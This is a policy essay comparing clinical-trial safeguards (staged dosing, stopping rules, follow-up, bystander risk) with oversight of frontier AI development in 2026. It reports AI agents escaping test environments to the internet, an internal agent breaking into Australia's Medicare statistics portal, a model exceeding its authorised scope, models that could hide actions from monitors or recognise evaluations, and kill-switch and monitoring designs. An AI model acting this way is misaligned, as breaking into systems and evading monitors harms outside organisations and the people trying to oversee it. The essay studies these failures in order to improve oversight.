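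The waiting period resembles the pause after a sentinel participant is dosed. Anthropic has begun its own trial version, waiting 14 days after training a model before using it for research into the next model's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. In medicine, investigators base the interval on how quickly the drug acts and how long it stays in the body. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI, so 14 days and 90 days are both guesses. The wait helps only if people use it to look for problems. Allowing safety work during the period gives researchers something to observe, but the model may then already be reading and changing the company's code.

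Some critics doubt that blocking powers or waiting periods go far enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports risk assessments but expects that a company could satisfy the rules on paper, and asks who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar's ban would be like a maximum dose in a drug trial, whereas Amodei wants evidence before each dose increase. A law could include both if someone could identify in advance the point at which people would lose control.

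### Why a safe step may say little about the next

Raising doses in stages protects drug volunteers because a low dose usually gives some warning about a higher one. In the TGN1412 trial, that warning failed because the first dose was already high on the dose-response curve. Nobody knows the equivalent curve for AI, and a series of models may fail completely at breaking into a network until one succeeds, leaving a reviewer who saw only the failures with no early sign of the ability. More frequent checkpoints would shorten the period in which an ability could appear unnoticed, but only if researchers were testing for it.

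The evidence can also get worse as capability rises. A blood test works as well at a high dose as at a low one, but Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing models' behaviour to degrade further as perplexity falls, and models to recognise more often that they are being trained or evaluated. A developer could then get clean results at a higher level because its tests had weakened. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence that the tests still work before accepting the results. This is one reason to put monitoring first, as OpenAI suggests.

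Tests of an earlier model reveal little about abilities that only its successor has, so a new model should start again with little access, just as a new drug starts at a low dose even if the company's previous drug was safe. Starting again each time would slow developers down, because they update their models often. After a minor update, reviewers could let a model move quickly through the steps its predecessor had passed, as long as tests found no new abilities, but this exception would not cover a large training run.

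The analogy also breaks down because a model could copy itself. A drug leaves the body and cannot reproduce, but a model that copied its weights to an outside computer could keep running after its developer had ended the experiment, and the exposure could grow without anyone approving an increase. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed self-replication among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and tests.

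Some vaccine trials are a closer parallel to AI experiments, because the vaccines contain live viruses that can pass from one person to another. In 2017, researchers at the University of Antwerp tested two new live polio vaccines on 30 adults, who spent 28 days in a closed village built from shipping containers. The researchers controlled the size of the dose but relied on containment to protect everyone else. AI developers need both measures too, because running only a few copies of a model limits exposure only while those copies cannot leave the test environment.

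### A phase 1 trial without doses

The word "phase" can make an ordinary AI study sound more careful than it is. The cancer specialist Vinay Prasad criticises a trial of medical AI in the *Lancet* that its investigators called phase 1. The trial involved no dose-finding, by the 3+3 rule or any other method. The best justification he can find for the label is that a third party could have stopped a patient from using the AI if it seemed unsafe. That is a safeguard, but investigators cannot use it to find out how much exposure is tolerable.

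Prasad is right that calling a test "phase 1" adds nothing if an AI company tests one version of a model under one set of conditions and then releases it to everyone. He also argues that phase 1 trials make no sense for AI in medicine because patients already ask chatbots about their health. He would instead randomly assign patients to care with or without AI and measure outcomes that matter to them, such as deaths within 30 days. His argument is strong for products in wide use, but it does not apply to a model still in training, which the public has not used and which may have abilities that no earlier model had.

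British proposals for medical AI suggest that stages can be useful even without a dose in the usual sense. In September 2026, the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended what it called "L-plates for learner drivers", after the signs British learners put on their cars. A new system would start work under supervision and tight controls and receive fuller authorisation later, according to BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*, a press release from a company that manages clinical trials. Each stage would give the system more freedom to act without someone checking, and regulators would monitor it throughout its life.

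This recommendation has no results yet, but it answers part of Prasad's objection. Regulators could write down what the system may do at each stage and what evidence would let it do more. The FDA's discussion paper describes some suitable early steps. After laboratory-style benchmarking, a developer could use "shadow deployment", in which a device processes real cases while doctors treat the patients without relying on it. A wrong answer then harms nobody, and the developer still learns how the device performs outside the laboratory.

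Medical AI has advantages that frontier models lack. A system for reading scans has a defined job, and a radiologist can check its work. Its mistakes mostly endanger the patients whose scans it reads. The harm from a general-purpose model given access to a company's network isn't confined in this way, so the early stages of testing would have to restrict where the model could act as well as how freely.

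Supervision can also weaken during the process. The British medicines regulator's AI Airlock, a programme for testing medical AI under close observation, drew on seven case studies and found that people tend to check a system less carefully as it proves reliable. A reviewer might therefore grant a model more freedom after a long run of good results, just when its supervisors are checking it less carefully. Before each increase, the reviewer could plant errors and see whether the supervisors catch them.

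## Rules for stopping

Small steps protect people only if someone stops when a step goes badly. By then the sponsor has spent a lot of money and the investigators want to finish, so they write the conditions for stopping into the protocol before the first dose. Such a condition is a stopping rule, and it has five parts:

- the event that triggers it
- who sees the data in which the event would appear
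- who decides to stop
- how quickly they must act
- what allows a restart

### Stopping a first-in-human trial

Under the European Medicines Agency's 2017 guidance, investigators testing a drug on healthy volunteers should halt dosing if one volunteer has a serious reaction, or if two in the same cohort have severe ones, even in different organs. A reaction counts if the drug may have caused it. It is serious if it leads to an outcome such as death, danger to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. "Severe" describes intensity, so a headache that keeps someone in bed for a day can be severe without being serious.

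The protocol should also specify whether a stop is final. If it isn't, investigators can resume dosing only after reviewing all the data and getting approval for a substantial amendment to the protocol. The sponsor can stop a trial on its own but needs permission to restart it. In the United States, a sponsor under a clinical hold also cannot resume until the FDA agrees.

Small trials have reason to stop after one serious reaction, because a second may never occur. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in 1% of people. If eight volunteers take it, the chance of seeing at least one reaction is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The chance of seeing two or more is only 0.3%, so a rule that waited for a second case would almost never stop the trial. In practice, two of the eight often receive a placebo, which lowers the 8% to 6%. Investigators would need to give the drug to about 300 people for a 95%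 chance of seeing at least one case.

Stopping rules in early trials catch common harms. If a drug harms 30% of people, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight volunteers who take it will be harmed. A rarer harm will probably go unnoticed until a later trial.

### Rennes, January 2016

The French company Biotrial ran the first human trial of BIA 10-2474, an enzyme-blocking drug, in Rennes for the Portuguese drug company Bial. On the evening of January 10, one of the six men taking 50 milligrams a day fell ill, and staff sent him to hospital. At about eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man's condition worsened, and Biotrial stopped dosing later that day. He died on January 17. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms.

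A hospital admission normally makes a reaction serious by definition, so the triggering event was easy to see. The failure was that nobody had to rule out the drug as the cause before the next dose, so dosing continued while the cause was unclear. French government inspectors later criticised Biotrial for not finding out enough about the man's condition that morning, and for not telling the other volunteers, who might have refused the dose. Biotrial maintained that it had followed the rules.

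The men had already taken five doses, so nobody can know whether skipping the sixth would have spared them. But delaying it by a few hours would have disrupted the trial very little. A better rule would have stopped dosing automatically after the admission and required the investigators to justify resuming it.

### Monitoring committees and early looks

In many larger trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. This keeps their expectations from affecting the results, but it also means they can't tell if more people are dying in one group. A monitoring committee can, because an independent statistician gives it the results for each group. The committee usually has a few doctors and at least one statistician, none with a financial stake in the drug. It recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor normally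 makes the final decision.

The sponsor doesn't see how the treatment groups compare while the trial is running. A company that knew its drug was slightly ahead might stop early and claim success, and one that knew its drug was behind might change what the trial measured. Doctors who heard the interim results might also stop enrolling patients.

In 1989, a monitoring committee reviewed a trial of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Many doctors already prescribed them and expected them to save lives. But 56 of the 730 patients taking either of two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped giving patients either drug.

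Committees need strict thresholds for stopping a trial early because each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If a drug has no effect, one comparison at the usual statistical threshold will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time, but a committee that looks up to five times and stops at the first apparent difference will be wrong about 14% of the time. Early results also come from fewer patients, so luck affects them more.

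A common solution is to demand much stronger evidence at first. In one widely used design with five looks at the data, the first look must show a difference so large that chance would produce it only about five times in a million. By the last look, the threshold is about four times in a hundred. Committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial for harm than for declaring a drug effective, because patients are worse off if a dangerous trial continues.

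METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is the closest an AI company has come to this arrangement. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions no power for METR to stop the run, and OpenAI's engineers can't train a model without seeing its results. They could still keep some data out of training, such as the alerts from the model's monitors. A model trained on those alerts might learn to avoid setting off the monitors while continuing to misbehave.

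### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly by making a decision after something had gone wrong.

| What stopped | For how long | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | From August, until each workload met them | Partly a threshold set beforehand |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Decision after an incident and early evidence about Astra |
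| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The same |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Decision after an incident |
| OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced with the decision | Decision after internal tests |
| Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, announced August 31 | Decision after incidents |
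| Anthropic's pretraining (the first phase of training) of new frontier models | Six weeks | Decision unrelated to incidents, according to Anthropic |

The work on Astra comes closest to following a rule fixed in advance, the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had halted some internal activities by August 10 because of the model's possible cyber threat. The company did not wait for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, just as European investigators should not wait for proof that a drug caused a reaction.

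The framework did not cover everything OpenAI wanted to stop. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it needs an approach that extends beyond the framework. It used the two-week pause to attack its own research systems, strengthen them and expand its monitoring. When it announced the pause, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

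OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of test results stopping the next step. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the danger before the public could use the model. But the company says only that it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so outsiders can't tell what result would have been good enough. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, almost always fail, but this is a different problem from a model exceeding its authority.

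### From alert to shutdown

In August, OpenAI also introduced a stopping rule for future training and testing. Its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, a default that was missing in Rennes.

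The September incident shows how hard such a rule can be to follow. A model working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through the faulty address setting. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. The August rule allowed at most an hour between detection and a pause. Reaching the internet from a training run looks like the kind of breach the rule was meant for, so either OpenAI treated this alert as less serious or its staff missed the deadline. As in Rennes, the exposure continued after people knew something was wrong.

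OpenAI announced a faster way to halt work, called Control Room, on November 9. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job requests an identification number from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, OpenAI requires an approved safety case for it.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission.
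3. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a researcher tells Control Room to withdraw the permission.
4. The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking each one afresh, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. OpenAI put the control in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs, and any researcher might leave out a stopping mechanism.

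This is a much better switch than one that depends on each researcher's code. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system has decided to stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. Control Room would have saved much time in September only if staff had spent much of the two and a half hours trying to shut the job down, rather than deciding whether to. OpenAI now also stops work automatically if its monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, so no human has to make the decision in this case.

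CIOL notes that the research process around a model can keep running after the switch stops the model, so a program the model had already started might continue to do damage. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room. It also has not said how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Frequent false alarms could make staff slower to act on a real one.

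### Who approved the restarts

The AI agents that OpenAI uses to test its barriers found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. As part of its evidence for restarting, the company reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that a capable model could exploit with some effort.

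OpenAI made the decision itself. In its public explanation, it didn't name the person or committee that approved this restart or the August ones. The Safety Advisory Group may have reviewed them and the board committee may have overseen them, but no outside body had to agree. Anthropic also made its own decisions to resume its evaluations and begin its delayed pretraining.

On October 22, three weeks after training had resumed, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found several new weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

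A developer could make its decision to restart more convincing by setting the test for it in advance. OpenAI did part of this when it prepared to redeploy a model that had bypassed users' restrictions. It replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved, with a new monitor in place. This is a sensible minimum, but it tests only known failures, and a monitor designed around those failures should do well on them.

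The problem of repeated looks can return when a developer tests whether a system is safe to restart. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing the restart test, and the developer's repairs make no difference. If it takes the test five times, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A reviewer should therefore see every attempt, including the failures, and require a new set of tests after each repair.

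### Does competition make voluntary stopping unstable?

A company that stops alone loses time and money while its rivals continue, and one of those rivals may cause the harm the company hoped to prevent. Each company could decide to continue whatever the others do, even if it would prefer that they all stopped.

Anthropic's changed policy supports this argument. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its decision could therefore depend on how quickly a rival was moving, even if the danger from its own model had not changed, whereas a drug sponsor may not keep giving volunteers a dangerous dose because another company is ahead.

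But both companies did stop. OpenAI says the security work caused great cost and delays to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Infocom reports that OpenAI also says it paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had argued in mid-August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had halted some of its evaluations and training. It did this without the pledge, so a company can evidently stop when no policy requires it to.

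These cases disprove the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but not the more plausible claim that it keeps pauses short and limited. The longest pause with a known length was six weeks, and both companies continued other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* observes that neither company was really stopping. The pauses may have been short because the companies quickly fixed the problems, or because longer ones would have hurt the companies too much. A pause of several months while a rival released a better model would be much stronger evidence against the competition argument.

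Public pressure may also have helped bring about the pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited a public letter on pacing AI development, which both companies had endorsed. The AI commentator Roon welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come before any loss of control. Anthropic's delayed pretraining might be such a pause if, as the company says, the delay was unrelated to incidents.

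Drug companies sometimes stop trials voluntarily too. After the death in Rennes, Janssen suspended trials of its own drug that blocked the same enzyme, although its volunteers had not suffered similar harm. Janssen did not have to decide alone whether the accident applied to its drug, because the FDA then examined the evidence on several such drugs and concluded in August 2016 that BIA 10-2474 was uniquely toxic.

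No equivalent authority tells AI developers when another company's accident should stop their work, or when they can safely resume. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene after a model took a risky action its developer did not intend, according to the Office of Ted Lieu. That could help in an emergency, but most medical stopping rules are meant to take effect before one begins.

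## Following up after exposure

Stopping a trial prevents new exposure, but people who have already taken the drug may fall ill years later. In a first-in-human trial, researchers may follow each volunteer for only a few weeks. Drug regulators rely on long observation of participants, reports of suspected harm, and further studies after approval to find later and rarer harms.

### What a short trial misses

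Long-term follow-up can detect delayed harm. Starting in 1999, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys who had almost no working immune system. They used a virus to insert a healthy gene into the boys' blood-forming cells. The treatment worked for most of them, but five developed leukaemia two to six years later, and one of them died. In some cells, the virus had inserted itself near genes that can drive cancer.

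The FDA's *Long Term Follow-up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends that companies watch for such delayed effects for 15 years after the riskiest therapies, including those that insert genes into a patient's DNA. Participants have annual examinations for at least five years, then answer questions once a year for another ten, according to RAPS's *Regulation of Regenerative Medicines*. For therapies using AAV, a virus that seldom inserts itself into DNA, the period is up to five years, according to Mondaq. The FDA also considers whether a therapy edits genes, stays active for a long time, or uses a virus that can lie dormant, according to the National Academies' *Integrating Gene-Based Therapies into Clinical Practice*.

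Reports from doctors and patients can reveal harms too rare for a trial to catch. The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in 1998. Within a year, health officials had 15 reports of infants whose bowels had become blocked after vaccination and told doctors to stop using the vaccine. Later estimates put the risk at around 1 in 10,000.

Reports work much less well when the harm is already common. Heart attacks are frequent in older people, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking the painkiller Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug. Vioxx had been on sale for five years when a trial of about 2,600 people, testing whether it prevented bowel polyps, showed the danger. In the trial, 46 patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

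### Missing reports and unfinished studies

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. US drug companies must report the serious reactions they learn about after a drug is approved, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients.

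Even complete reports would not give the rate of harm, because the regulator may not know how many people took the drug. Suppose it receives 60 reports, which are 6% of the true number, so 1,000 people have had the reaction. If ten million people took the drug, the risk is 1 in 10,000. If only 100,000 did, it is 1 in 100. The regulator would also need to know how many of the 1,000 would have fallen ill anyway.

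Studies after approval can answer these questions, but companies often don't finish them. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg found that about five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments. Steven Woloshin and colleagues (2017) examined 614 studies from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed just over half of them and had not started a fifth of them. In 2022, HHS's inspector general looked at drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on stand-in measures. Of 278 applications, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

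These figures cover different kinds of study, so they don't show a trend. They suggest that a promise to study a product later is a poor substitute for evidence beforehand, since the company is already selling the product. A reviewer of AI might have more leverage, because developers produce new models every few months. The reviewer could refuse to consider a developer's next model until the developer had finished the studies it promised for the last one.

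### Following records when there is no list of people

Trial investigators have a list of participants and know how to reach them. An AI developer may have a list of its users, but its model may harm people who have never used it. An agent that can reach the internet could affect anyone who runs a website.

The developer can instead keep detailed records of what its models did and search them again later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs from its training and evaluations. Searching old records is a little like testing stored blood samples for a newly identified virus. The records also partly solve the missing-denominator problem, because the developer can count its runs, although outsiders won't know the total unless it tells them.

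But these records show only what the model did. If an agent copied a password, the records would not show who used it afterwards, so someone would still have to contact the password's owner. The FDA's approach to gene therapy suggests basing the length of follow-up on how long effects might last. An agent that read a public web page probably needs little follow-up. If an agent left a program on someone else's server, or produced data for training another model, the effects may outlast the experiment, so the agent's developer should keep the records and continue checking for longer.

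### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review found a case in Australia from June 2026, when one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which follows the case through emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It then read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

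| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
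| September 24 | The government announced the breach | 97 |

The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no sign that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said he was deeply disappointed by the delay in telling the government.

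Comparing this with a US drug trial requires knowing when the deadline starts. According to Advarra's *The Must-Haves of FDA and Common Rule Reporting Requirements*, the seven-day limit for fatal or life-threatening reactions starts when the sponsor first receives the information. According to the FDA website, the 15-day limit also starts then. But under the regulation itself, in a copy at LegalFix, the 15 days start when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting, which leaves room for delay.

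Neither deadline would have started on June 19, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. The deadlines should instead be compared with the time OpenAI took to email the agency after documenting the breach, which was 29 days or more, about twice the 15-day limit and four times the seven-day limit. The 15-day limit is the closer match because the breach did not threaten anyone's life. That deadline would have passed on August 27 at the latest.

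The longer delay was the 54 days before August 12, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened it. Trial staff examine volunteers on scheduled days, so they would rarely miss a serious reaction for seven weeks. OpenAI wasn't checking the run closely enough to notice the intrusion, and the Australian government didn't detect it either, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Sometimes the victim notices first. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and shut down the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to a test. But a small organisation with an old website may have no one monitoring it for intrusions.

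The government was responsible for some of the delay after September 10. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach for another nine days. A developer whose agents can reach other people's systems should know beforehand whom to call in each government.

### What developers must report

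California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes developers of frontier models report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of incident:

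- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

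Events inside a laboratory can count as incidents, and the reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But an incident that hurts nobody is reportable only if it is of the fourth kind or does more than $1 billion in damage. A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Medicare breach did less damage, so it probably fell below the threshold too.

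Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the fourth category gets the order backwards, because a developer may need a full investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive or whether the danger has increased, yet the report is meant to start that investigation. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as aiming to give policymakers more evidence about AI risks, and the high threshold also fits badly with that aim.

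Drug rules require reporting at a much lower threshold. Under eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, an adverse event is any untoward medical occurrence associated with a drug's use, whether or not the drug is thought to have caused it. The sponsor must tell the FDA about any serious, unexpected event that it reasonably suspects the drug caused. It must also report findings from animal studies that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no participant has fallen ill. A model's escape from a test is a similar warning even if it hurts no one, but California's law would usually let the developer keep the escape private.

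A lower threshold can bring in many uninformative reports. John Jarow and colleagues at the FDA audited 160 urgent safety reports from cancer drug trials and found in 2016 that only 22 were informative. A company with billions of agent runs could send far more reports than a state office could read. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice followed by details for urgent cases, and periodic summaries for much of the rest. That seems workable if developers include in the summaries how many runs they searched. California's form requires only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved.

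The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for a first report. They range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

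If the portal had belonged to a French agency, the five-day limit could have applied, which would have required OpenAI to report by August 17. OpenAI could have argued that a breach exposing file names and aggregate statistics was not serious. How the rules apply to unreleased models is also open to dispute, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but companies that sign the code agree to track serious incidents throughout a model's life.

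California may expand its incident reporting rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the resulting recommendations would expand reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, but they need legislation to take effect.

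A shorter deadline still does nothing about incidents that go undiscovered because a developer never searches its records. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports a proposal from OpenAI that would help, which is for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose confidential information. The law should also require developers to tell the victim, because Services Australia would not have learned from a report to California that it needed to repair its portal.

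Outsiders will learn little from the present system for reporting AI incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state will instead produce an anonymised annual summary. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. By contrast, the FDA publishes a database of adverse event reports on approved drugs, which independent researchers can search for patterns.

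### Recalling a model

Follow-up is most useful when someone can act on the findings. Drug recalls depend on batch numbers and records of who bought each batch. Pharmacies return their stock, patients stop taking the drug, and most drugs leave the body within days or weeks. If an AI model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it much faster by cutting off every user at once.

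A developer that has published a model's weights has no complete record of the copies. A hosting site can delete the file, and the developer can issue a warning or a safer version, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using them. They may also have modified the model and shared it under another name. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state's recommendations would let officials order an immediate halt to a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Such an order could stop the copies a developer runs, but officials would have to find all the copies held by other people.

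Doctors who insert a gene into a patient's DNA can't take it out again, so they watch for leukaemia and treat it if it appears. Developers can't take back published weights either, but if they discovered a dangerous ability in the model, they could warn the people most at risk. Companies could then repair a software flaw that the model was good at exploiting. A warning would help much less if the model could guide someone through making a pathogen. As a precaution, a developer could offer a model only through its own service for several months before publishing the weights, so that some of the late harms can appear while the developer can still switch it off.

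## Risks to people who never agreed to take part

In a first-in-human trial, a board may let researchers give healthy volunteers a drug that will not benefit them, partly because the volunteers have heard the risks and accepted them when they could have refused. A volunteer's consent cannot cover a neighbour who catches a virus from them, or a hospital whose computers an AI model attacks. A recall or a warning reaches these outsiders only after the experiment has put them at risk.

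### What a US board may count

Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule (eCFR), boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. This exclusion makes sense because a board could otherwise block research on policing or immigration if its members disliked the political implications of the likely results.

The exclusion concerns what people later do with the findings. It doesn't apply when a volunteer in a vaccine trial infects his wife, because that harm doesn't come from using the findings. The rules contain very little about this kind of direct harm. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, identifies two exceptions. Institutions must report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others", and boards must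 consider the fetus when a pregnant woman takes part. The general criteria for approving a study mention only subjects, but they don't forbid boards from considering other people, and many boards do.

Suppose researchers publish a way to train models to be better hackers, and criminals use it two years later. A board would have to ignore that harm as a long-range effect. If a model broke into a hospital's network during the experiment, the harm would be direct and the exclusion would not apply. Many of the fears about frontier AI, such as mass unemployment or cheaper weapons, concern what people will do with the results of research. Even if the law required a board to review every AI experiment, the board could not consider these harms unless the law also changed the exclusion.

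### Are bystanders a review board's business?

SACHRP draws several examples of risks to bystanders in medical research from a 2005 article by the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman. A patient in a gene therapy trial may shed the virus that carries the new gene and pass it to a nurse. A study that finds an inherited form of dementia in a participant may burden relatives with news they never asked for.

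David Resnik and Richard Sharp discussed the protection of third parties in 2006. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, a 2008 paper, summarises the argument that, because researchers should avoid causing harm, they and their review boards should address risks to third parties that they can identify and prevent. In 2007, the philosopher Daniel Hausman questioned whether this was a job for review boards. Sceptics can point out that drivers and builders also put strangers at risk, and that general law governs them without an ethics committee. They also worry about "mission creep", in which boards take on more duties and do their main one worse. Hospitals already have separate, more expert committees for radiation and biological hazards.

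SACHRP recommends that boards consider risks to outsiders only when those risks are greater than the ordinary risks of daily life, and that they rely on specialist committees where these exist. It advises boards to judge a risk by its probability, size and foreseeability, and by how directly the research causes it. If a volunteer infects a relative, for example, the research has directly caused the illness. But the board need not have considered the risk that the relative would then have a rare reaction to an unusual treatment for the infection, because the treatment would have caused that reaction.

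The committee's best evidence comes from the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. From 1975, the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result. If researchers owe such people something after a study, someone should arguably have to consider them before it starts.

Some recent HIV studies raise a similar problem. Participants stop taking their medication so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. If it does, participants can infect their partners. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* reports a case in which this happened, and says that partners normally don't know about the risk and get no direct benefit from the study.

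*How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* argues that the partners need protections of their own. It rejects calling them participants to give them the usual protections, because being at risk from a study is different from being studied. The same objection applies with more force to AI, where anyone with a computer on the internet might have to count as a participant.

### The Zika panel

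In 2016, two US government research institutes received a proposal to study a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers with Zika, a virus spread mainly by mosquitoes. They asked an independent panel of nine people whether such a trial could be ethical. The panel published its report as *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017).

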